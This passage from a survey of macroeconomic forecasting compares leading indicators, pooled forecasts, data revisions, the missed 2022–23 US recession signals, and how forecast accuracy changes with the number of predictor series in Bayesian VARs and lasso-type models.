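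The same economists extended the comparison to six large industrialised countries in *Pooling versus model selection for nowcasting GDP with many predictors*. The accuracy of single models again varied considerably over time, while pooled nowcasts were stable. Model selection sometimes beat the benchmarks, but the results depended heavily on the selection method. The earlier *Out-of-sample Performance of Leading Indicators for the German Business Cycle* (Dreger and Schumacher, 2005) found that single indicators did not improve on an autoregression, but combined forecasts did at every horizon.

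*Should We Trust in Leading Indicators?* (Drechsel and Scheufele, 2010) examined forecasts of German GDP and industrial production before and during the 2008–09 recession. Only a few single-indicator models performed well before the recession, but many improved relative to the benchmark during it. Surveys did best at short horizons, while financial indicators, such as the gap between risky and safe interest rates, improved at longer horizons.

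Indicator models still made large errors in forecasting the recession, as did professional forecasters (Drechsel and Scheufele, 2011, *The Financial Crisis from a Forecaster's Perspective*). An autoregression responds slowly to a sudden collapse, so an indicator that points in the right direction can beat it and still miss most of the fall. Pooled forecasts also beat the autoregression, but several individual models did better than the pool.

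### How revisions affect the rankings

Stock and Watson used revised data, as did Kuzin and colleagues. This matters little for asset prices, which are not revised, but it can favour output data over surveys.

Suppose GDP growth has a variance of 1. A survey measures it with an independent error of variance 1.5, and the final figures for industrial production measure it with an error of variance 1. In final data, production is the better indicator and gets 60 percent of the weight in the best combination. But if the first release of production contains a further error of variance 1, which later revisions remove, the survey is the better indicator on the day of the forecast, and production should get only 43 percent of the weight.

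In *Should forecasters use real-time data to evaluate leading indicator models*, Heinisch and Scheufele (2017) found that using real-time instead of final data had little effect on how indicator models for German GDP ranked. But it did affect the best combination of surveys with production and orders, and a forecaster who relied on final data could give surveys too little weight.

The effect can be larger for a composite index, because its compilers revise its list of components as well as the data. In 1991 Diebold and Rudebusch tested the official US leading index using the versions available at the time of each forecast, and found that most of its apparent value for predicting industrial production disappeared.

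### The recession signals of 2022–23

The yield curve and the Leading Economic Index both gave strong recession signals in 2022. The gap between the ten-year Treasury yield and the federal funds rate had turned negative before each of the eight American recessions from 1969 to 2020. It had also turned negative in 1966 and briefly in 1998, but no recession followed soon afterwards. In late 2022 it turned negative again and remained so for about two years. The Leading Economic Index did not rise in any month between February 2022 and February 2024, according to figures published at the time, and from autumn 2022 the Conference Board forecast a recession.

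No recession came, and GDP grew by almost 3 percent in both 2023 and 2024. The Conference Board withdrew its recession forecast in February 2024 but still expected growth to slow to near zero in the second and third quarters of that year. GDP grew at an annual rate of about 3 percent in both quarters.

Economists have offered reasonable explanations. Many households and firms had borrowed at low fixed rates before 2022, so higher short-term rates affected them slowly. Households also shifted spending from goods back to services after the pandemic, which hurt manufacturers more than the rest of the economy. Four of the ten components of the Leading Economic Index measure hours or orders in manufacturing, so a manufacturing slump pulls down all four even if services, which make up most of GDP, are growing.

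Most of these explanations came after the event, as we would expect from Stock and Watson's argument. This is also only one episode, and a missed recession call doesn't necessarily mean a bad forecast of quarterly growth. But the yield curve's reputation rested on only eight recessions, and it had already stopped forecasting GDP growth reliably after 1985.

### Choosing again at each date

One remedy is to repeat the selection whenever new data arrive, but it is hard to decide how much of the past to use. A long history can keep an indicator on the list for years after it has stopped working, while a short one makes the selection depend more on chance. The strongest of 100 useless indicators will typically have a correlation with growth of about 0.58 over 20 quarters, compared with 0.35 over 60 quarters.

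Stock and Watson report that estimating small models on recent data only, or letting their weights drift over time, often made forecasts worse. These methods adapt faster, but they also add estimation error, which can outweigh the benefit. Banerjee and colleagues compared a moving ten-year window with all the data since 1975 and found that neither was clearly better.

### Pooling as protection

Pooling forecasts limits the damage when one indicator fails. If one of 20 equally weighted forecasts is wrong by an extra four points, the average moves by only 0.2 points. This works even if the forecaster doesn't know that an indicator has failed.

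In Stock and Watson's study, the pooled asset-price forecast for American GDP was 24 percent better than the autoregression in the first period and about as accurate in the second. Pooling produced smaller gains than the best indicators but avoided their large losses.

This protection depends on the forecasts failing at different times. Stock and Watson also pooled forecasts from models that each contained the interest rate gap plus one other indicator. The gains were smaller and less reliable, probably because all the models became less accurate when the interest rate gap stopped predicting GDP.

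A pool also needs reasonably good forecasts. Most of the GDP forecasts that Banerjee and colleagues pooled were worse than the autoregression, and the median forecast usually was too.

### A large panel as insurance

Factor forecasts offer similar protection. If one series stops following the common factor, the other series still measure that factor. Banerjee and colleagues note that principal components can still recover the factors when the series' responses to them change, as long as the changes are limited.

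The insurance does not require a very large panel. Take the clean series from the earlier example, in which the factor explains half the variance of each one, and suppose that some of them lose all connection with it. The table shows how much of the variance of a plain average the factor explains:

| Series in the average | All working | After some fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3, of which 1 fails | 75% | 57% |
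| 10, of which 1 fails | 91% | 89% |
| 100, of which 10 fail | 99% | 99% |

Going from three series to ten provides most of the protection against an indicator failing. This assumes that the series have equal weights and fail independently, so ten factory indicators would be much less safe than ten from different parts of the economy.

A large panel does not protect a forecast against a change in how GDP responds to the factor. Suppose growth equals 0.8 times the factor plus noise, where the factor and the noise each have a variance of 1, and the 0.8 then falls to 0.2. A forecaster who keeps using 0.8 has an expected squared error of 1.36, even with a perfect measure of the factor, while one who ignores the panel and forecasts average growth has an error of 1.04. Adding more series would not correct the coefficient, and a short list that tracks the same factor would have the same problem.

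Re-estimating the coefficient helps only slowly. With 80 quarters from before the change and 20 from after it, the estimate would be about 0.68 and the expected squared error 1.23. Using only the latest 20 quarters would reduce the error to about 1.05. If nothing had changed, the short window would also give 1.05, but the full history would give 1.01. The forecaster has to choose between the short window and the full history without knowing whether a change has occurred.

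American forecasters seem to have faced a change of this kind in the mid-1980s. In 2006 D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico used 131 monthly series to compare forecasts before and after that time. Forecasts from the whole panel, from the Federal Reserve's staff and from private professionals all lost much of their advantage over naive forecasts of output and inflation.

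## Small, medium and large sets compared directly

Outside factor models, most studies that keep the method fixed and change only the list of series use vector autoregressions, which forecast each series from the past values of all the series. A 2026 study of US GDP also changes only the list of series, but uses lasso-type regressions.

### Vector autoregressions with 3 to 131 series

In *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions*, Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010) compared systems of 3, 7, 20 and 131 monthly US series. They forecast employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate, but not GDP. The smallest system contained only those three series. The next added commodity prices, the money supply and two measures of bank reserves. The system of 20 also included well-known aggregate series such as industrial production, unemployment, housing starts and share prices. The largest used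 a whole Stock and Watson panel, which included many series on single industries.

Bańbura and colleagues used 13 lags in every equation and re-estimated the systems on the latest ten years of data before each forecast. They also tightened the prior as they added series. When the number of series rose 6.6-fold, from 20 to 131, the prior variance of each coefficient fell by a factor of about 9.5.

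The table shows MSFEs for 1971–2003 relative to a random walk with drift, which expects each series to keep changing at its average rate:

| Target and horizon | 3 series | 7 series | 20 series | 131 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1 month | 1.14 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Employment, 3 months | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Employment, 12 months | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Consumer prices, 1 month | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
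| Consumer prices, 3 months | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Consumer prices, 12 months | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Federal funds rate, 1 month | 1.86 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Federal funds rate, 3 months | 1.77 | 1.28 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Federal funds rate, 12 months | 2.59 | 1.61 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The medium set of 20 series achieved more than 90 percent of the improvement between the smallest and largest systems for prices and the interest rate, and about 80 percent for employment. Bańbura and colleagues conclude that forecasters need little detail beyond the 20 main series. That is fair for prices and the interest rate but understates the gain for employment, where the other 111 series cut the squared error by a further 17 to 27 percent. The large panel may have helped more with employment because it includes employment in many industries.

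The three-variable system did badly partly because it used no shrinkage. Each equation had 39 lag coefficients estimated from 120 months of data, which raises the expected squared error by about half, according to the formula in the first section. When Bańbura and colleagues let a statistical criterion choose the number of lags, the relative error one month ahead fell from 1.14 to 0.73 for employment and from 0.89 to 0.55 for consumer prices. Compared with this improved system, the medium set reduced the squared error by 27 percent for employment and 11 percent for prices, rather than the 54 and 45 percent measured against the original system. So a good part of the apparent benefit of adding series came from estimating the model more carefully.

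The same effect is larger in the seven-variable system. With 13 lags and plain least squares, its relative error for employment one month ahead was 7.56, compared with 0.68 with the prior.

González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2026), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, similarly found that choosing a suitable amount of shrinkage narrowed the differences between vector autoregressions with different numbers of lags. Rankings of these models without shrinkage could be quite different from rankings with it. Rankings of small, medium and large predictor sets could also depend on whether shrinkage is used.

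### GDP forecasts with 3 to 168 series

Koop (2013), in *Forecasting with Medium and Large Bayesian VARs*, ran a similar test with GDP among the targets, using 168 quarterly American series from 1959 to 2008. The smallest system contained GDP, consumer prices and the federal funds rate. The next two had 20 and 40 series, nearly all of them broad totals or well-known indicators, and the largest added mostly the components of totals that were already there. The forecasts began in 1970. These are the MSFEs relative to a random walk, with the prior of Bańbura and colleagues and estimation on all past data:

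| Target and horizon | 3 series | 20 series | 40 series | 168 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 1 quarter | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| GDP, 4 quarters | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Consumer prices, 1 quarter | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Consumer prices, 4 quarters | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Federal funds rate, 1 quarter | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Federal funds rate, 4 quarters | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

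For GDP, the first 20 series produced roughly three quarters of the total gain one quarter ahead and two thirds of it four quarters ahead. Using 40 series, still a medium set, produced all of the gain one quarter ahead and 85 percent of it four quarters ahead. Adding the last 128 series made the one-quarter forecast slightly worse and the four-quarter forecast about 5 percent better.

The levels in this table look more impressive than they are because the benchmark is a random walk, which forecasts that GDP growth will repeat last quarter's rate. Growth usually moves back towards its average after an unusual quarter, so always predicting average growth would also beat the random walk comfortably.

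The three-variable system again had no shrinkage with this prior. But Koop tried several others, including some that decide from the data which coefficients to shrink almost to zero. The next table takes the prior that turned out best for GDP at each size:

| Horizon and estimation sample | 3 series | 20 series | 40 series | 168 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter, all past data | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
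| 1 quarter, last ten years | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 4 quarters, all past data | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 4 quarters, last ten years | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Shrinkage made the biggest difference in the last row, where the three-variable system had scored 1.13 without it. Even after shrinkage, the 40-series system's squared error was 7 to 22 percent below the three-variable system's. Picking the best prior with hindsight should favour the small system, because computing limits allowed seven priors with 3 or 20 series but only five with 40 and three with 168. The medium set's advantage for GDP therefore looks real, though much smaller than it appears without shrinkage.

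The best set size also depends on the prior. With one of the selection priors, the relative error for GDP one quarter ahead rose from 0.63 with 3 series to 0.68 with 20 and 0.70 with 40. A researcher who tried only that prior would have concluded that small sets are best.

The systems were compared 24 times, across three targets, two horizons, two estimation samples and two scoring methods. The small system won nine comparisons and each of the other systems won five, but none of the small system's wins was for GDP scored by MSFE. In those comparisons, the 40-series system won both one quarter ahead, and the 168-series system won both four quarters ahead, one of them narrowly.

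The second score assessed each model's full range of likely outcomes, and larger models could do much worse on it. With ten-year samples and the prior of Bańbura and colleagues, the 168-series system had a slightly lower squared error for GDP one quarter ahead than the 20-series system. But in a typical quarter it gave the actual growth rate less than a fifth of the probability density that the smaller system did. The larger system required estimates of 14,196 error variances and covariances, and uncertainty about them made its ranges far too wide. A simpler prior that treated the errors of different equations as unrelated avoided the problem. So the MSFE alone is not enough to judge added series when a forecaster publishes a range as well as a central figure.

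### Later work with the same data

In *High Dimensional Forecasting via Interpretable Vector Autoregression*, Nicholson, Wilms and colleagues (2018) used Koop's sets of 40 and 168 series to test a relative of the grouped lasso that removes a series's distant lags before its recent ones. The test covered the 61 quarters from late 1992 to the end of 2007.

Averaged over all the series in each set, the squared error of one version of their method was 24 percent below that of the historical average with 40 series and 22 percent below it with 168. The larger set includes 128 series that the smaller one lacks, so these averages cover different targets and don't show which set forecasts a given target better.

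They reported GDP results only for the large set. Their most flexible version had a squared error 13 percent lower than that of a forecast of average growth one quarter ahead, but 6 percent higher four quarters ahead. The large Bayesian system did far worse than in Koop's test, with a squared error almost twice that of the average-growth forecast and about 10 percent higher than the random walk's. Both studies used nearly the same data and type of prior.

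Koop and Nicholson and colleagues set the amount of shrinkage differently, which may explain part of the difference. Koop chose the amount that matched the small system's fit for the three main targets on data up to 1969. Nicholson and colleagues chose the amount that gave the best forecasts of all 168 series between 1977 and 1992, a much more turbulent period than the one that followed. The calm after 1992 also made average growth a hard forecast to improve on. In Nicholson and colleagues' data, its squared error was 57 percent as large as the random walk's, so a model with a relative MSFE of 0.55 against the random walk would have been almost no improvement on average growth.

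The more recent *Replication*, a worked example by the software company Aptech, uses monthly American data to January 2026. It reports that accuracy did not deteriorate as a Bayesian system grew from 3 to 68 series. This is weaker than the improvement Bańbura and colleagues found, and supports only the claim that extra series do no harm if shrinkage is strong enough.

### Ten indicators or thirty series

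In *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions*, Corillon, Smeekes and Wilms (2026) compared a small and a medium set of predictors of quarterly US GDP growth, using data from 1992 to mid-2025. The small set has ten indicators plus past values of GDP. Initial unemployment claims and an index of financial conditions are weekly. The other eight indicators are monthly: retail sales, the unemployment rate, payroll employment, industrial production, manufacturers' new orders, housing starts, building permits and consumer prices. With three months of lags for each indicator, the small set has 49 terms.

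The medium set has 30 series and 398 terms. It adds daily share indexes, a measure of expected share-price volatility, an index of policy uncertainty, and more series on income, sales, housing and prices. The listed GDP series has the code the St. Louis Fed uses for GDP before adjusting for prices, so the target is probably nominal growth.

The StarTime method splits the weight on each lag into parts. The weight on one week's unemployment claims, for example, is the sum of a part for that week, a part shared by all weeks of the month and a part shared by the whole quarter. A lasso-type penalty then sets many parts to zero. If only the quarterly part is not zero, the model in effect uses the quarter's average, and if all the parts are zero, the series drops out. Simple StarTime keeps the penalised weights, while Post StarTime re-estimates the model after this selection. The third method, MIDAS-ML,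 is the sparse-group lasso with smooth lag curves.

Corillon and colleagues estimated each model on the previous 105 quarters and tested it on 26, from 2019 to mid-2025. They treated the eight quarters of 2020 and 2021 as the pandemic. The table gives MSFEs multiplied by 1,000, for growth measured as a fraction per quarter:

| Method | Small set, all quarters | Medium set, all quarters | Small set, without pandemic | Medium set, without pandemic |
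|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post StarTime, nowcast | 0.198 | 0.332 | 0.017 | 0.044 |
| Post StarTime, next quarter | 0.459 | 0.342 | 0.023 | 0.036 |
| Simple StarTime, nowcast | 0.239 | 0.695 | 0.015 | 0.056 |
| Simple StarTime, next quarter | 0.401 | 0.664 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| MIDAS-ML, nowcast | 0.365 | 0.749 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| MIDAS-ML, next quarter | 0.302 | 0.356 | 0.022 | 0.028 |

The small set had the lower error in five of the six comparisons over the full period and in all six outside the pandemic. The exception was Post StarTime's forecast for the next quarter, where the medium set's squared error was 25 percent lower. Corillon and colleagues overlook this exception when they write that the small set had the lower overall error with every method.

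Outside the pandemic, the typical error of the Post StarTime nowcast was about 0.4 percentage points of quarterly growth with the small set and 0.7 with the medium set, compared with about 0.5 for an autoregression. With the small set, all six forecasts beat the autoregression in those quarters. With the medium set, three of the six did worse than the autoregression, so adding series to the first ten indicators eliminated these models' advantage.

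These results have several limitations for forecasters. Corillon and colleagues used revised data and assumed that every figure for the current quarter was already available when they made the nowcast. They also chose the small set by economic reasoning, guided by three decades of experience. With so few quarters, the differences could be due to chance. They applied a test that discards any model significantly less accurate than the best one, and it discarded none, not even a random walk, whether or not the pandemic quarters were included.

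The small and medium sets also differ in more than the number of series. The medium set adds 349 terms, and 300 of them come from five daily series with 60 lags each. Daily share prices are noisy indicators of quarterly output, and two of the three share indexes are closely related to the third. A medium set with 19 extra monthly series would have added only 57 terms and might have done better.

### How eight quarters decide an average

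As in the euro-area nowcasts described earlier, most of the average error comes from the pandemic. Its eight quarters account for 91 to 98 percent of the total squared error in each of the twelve full-period figures above.

An example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose that two models forecast 26 quarters, one of which contains a collapse. Model A misses by 0.4 points in every ordinary quarter and by 8 points in the collapse. Model B misses by 0.6 points and 7.5 points. The squared errors add up to

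A: 25 × 0.4² + 8² = 4 + 64 = 68,

B: 25 × 0.6² + 7.5² = 9 + 56.25 = 65.25.

Model B ranks first in the comparison, although Model A was more accurate in 25 of the 26 quarters. A bank that used this ranking to choose a model for ordinary times would wrongly choose Model B.

Over the full period, MIDAS-ML's small-set forecasts for the next quarter were more accurate than its nowcasts, even though the nowcasts had three more months of data. Outside the pandemic, the nowcasts were more accurate, as expected, with a squared error of 0.015 compared with 0.022 for the forecasts.

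A longer test period reduces the problem but does not remove it. Corillon and colleagues repeated the exercise with 66-quarter estimation windows, which left 65 quarters to forecast, from 2009 to mid-2025. The medium set then won four of the six full-period comparisons, by 2 to 14 percent. Outside the pandemic, the small set again won all six, by 23 to 34 percent. Changing the length of the estimation window therefore changed the full-period winner but not the winner outside the pandemic.

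The pandemic quarters still affected the models' estimates, even though they were left out of the scores. In the shorter test, 14 of the 18 ordinary quarters came after 2021, when the data used to estimate each model already included the collapse and rebound. A regression fits those extreme quarters closely at the expense of the others, and one with 398 terms can do so more easily, which could have exaggerated the small set's lead. But the small set also did best in the longer test, where 43 of the 57 ordinary quarters came before the pandemic.

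Researchers who use vector autoregressions have tried to limit this effect inside the model, and *Bayesian VARs of the U.S. economy before and during the pandemic* (2023) describes several approaches. Lenza and Primiceri give the pandemic months less weight, according to how volatile they were. Others assume that very large shocks are more common than a normal distribution implies, so that a single collapse moves the estimates less. Forecasters would learn more from a comparison of set sizes that used one of these methods and reported ordinary quarters separately than from one average over the whole period.

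### Industrial production in Europe and GDP several years ahead

In 2015, Camba-Mendez, Kapetanios and colleagues compared a small and a large set of indicators for forecasting industrial production growth in four euro-area economies. They were mainly interested in methods. When the set was small, the automatic leading indicator, a dynamic factor model that condenses a handful of series into one or more common movements, did well against other ways of condensing the data. They also saw a use for two other methods in an average of several forecasts: partial least squares, which weights the series by how they move with the target, and automated selection. The best method may therefore depend on the size of the set, so comparing sizes with only one method is risky.

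Small models have also done well at much longer horizons. *Financial-Cycle Ratios and Medium-Term Predictions of GDP* (Moramarco, 2021) forecasts American GDP growth over the next one to five years, using a pool of 262 quarterly series from 1960 to 2017. Two ratios stood out: house prices divided by the average rent of the past ten years, and the debts of unincorporated businesses, most of them small, divided by business income. Models with just one of these ratios and past growth beat large Bayesian vector autoregressions, factor models and averages of many forecasts.

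When houses are expensive relative to rents, growth over the following five years tends to be low, with a correlation of −0.7. The business debt ratio is also negatively correlated with growth over the next three years, at −0.61. Over a single year, though, the OECD's composite leading indicator fitted the data best of all 262 candidates, so the best choice of indicator may depend on how far ahead the forecast looks.

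Hindsight is again a problem, because Moramarco picked the two ratios from a large pool with most of the years since 1970 in view, and that period contains only about ten separate five-year stretches. With ten independent observations, the best of 262 unrelated series with no predictive value would typically show a correlation of about 0.8, though real series overlap, which leaves less room for chance. Moramarco also reports that both ratios ranked among the best predictors before, during and after the financial crisis, and there are good economic reasons to link housing and debt to later growth. The result still supports these two ratios at long horizons, but it is only weak evidence for short lists in general.

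### Why the comparisons disagree

The main comparisons on American data come out as follows. All percentages refer to squared errors:

| Study | Target and horizon | Number of series | Data | Winner and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bańbura and colleagues | Employment, 1–12 months | 3, 7, 20, 131 | Revised | 131 series, 17–27% below 20 series |
| Bańbura and colleagues | Consumer prices and federal funds rate, 1–12 months | 3, 7, 20, 131 | Revised | 131 series, 0–7% below 20 series |
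| Koop, prior of Bańbura and colleagues | GDP, 1 quarter | 3, 20, 40, 168 | Revised | 40 series, 22% below 3 and 3% below 168 |
| Koop, prior of Bańbura and colleagues | GDP, 4 quarters | 3, 20, 40, 168 | Revised | 168 series, 27% below 3 and 5% below 40 |
| Nicholson and colleagues | Average over all series, 1 quarter | 40, 168 | Revised | No clear winner; 24% and 22% below the historical average |
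| Corillon and colleagues, 2019–2025 | GDP, nowcast and 1 quarter | 11, 30 | Revised | 11 series in five of six, by 15–66%; 30 series in one, by 25% |
| Same, without pandemic | GDP, nowcast and 1 quarter | 11, 30 | Revised | 11 series in all six, by 17–73% |
| Corillon and colleagues, 2009–2025 | GDP, nowcast and 1 quarter | 11, 30 | Revised | 30 series in four of six, by 2–14% |
| Same, without pandemic | GDP, nowcast and 1 quarter | 11, 30 | Revised | 11 series in all six, by 23–34% |
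| Moramarco | GDP, 1–5 years | 1 indicator against large models | Revised, with some real-time checks | Models with one financial ratio |

The findings conflict most on near-term GDP, where Koop found that 40 series beat 3 and Corillon and colleagues found that 11 beat 30. Differences in what the sets contain explain much of this conflict. Koop's three series are GDP, prices and an interest rate. Going from 3 to 20 series added housing starts and share prices, and going from 20 to 40 added consumer expectations, new orders, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates and an index of help-wanted advertising. Corillon and colleagues' small set already had orders, permits and unemployment claims. Adding leading indicators to a system that has almost none should help more than adding share indexes and price measures to one that has several.

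On this reading, forecasters in both studies gain a lot from the first ten or twenty well-chosen series, but it remains unclear whether the next twenty help. Koop's results suggest that they can, by 6 to 10 percent for GDP when each size has its best prior. Those twenty were also mostly broad and well known. The last 128 components added little.

The methods also control estimation error in different ways. The Bayesian systems that improved with size kept every series and shrank the coefficients more as the set grew. The models of Corillon and colleagues had to select among hundreds of terms, many of them close substitutes, with only 66 or 105 quarters of data. With 66-quarter windows, the small-set model for the next quarter always used the latest month of retail sales and industrial production. In the medium set, no term appeared in even 35 percent of the forecasts. The medium set still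 contained the useful series, but the procedure no longer selected them reliably.

Nicholson and colleagues found that selection worked with 168 series and the Bayesian systems failed. This conflicts with the results above, which would suggest using shrinkage for large sets and selection only for small ones. The Bayesian systems probably shrank too little for the calm years in which they were tested. A large set can match or beat a medium one when the forecaster gets the amount of shrinkage right, but the forecaster has to choose that amount from past data, and a bad choice does more harm as the number of series grows.
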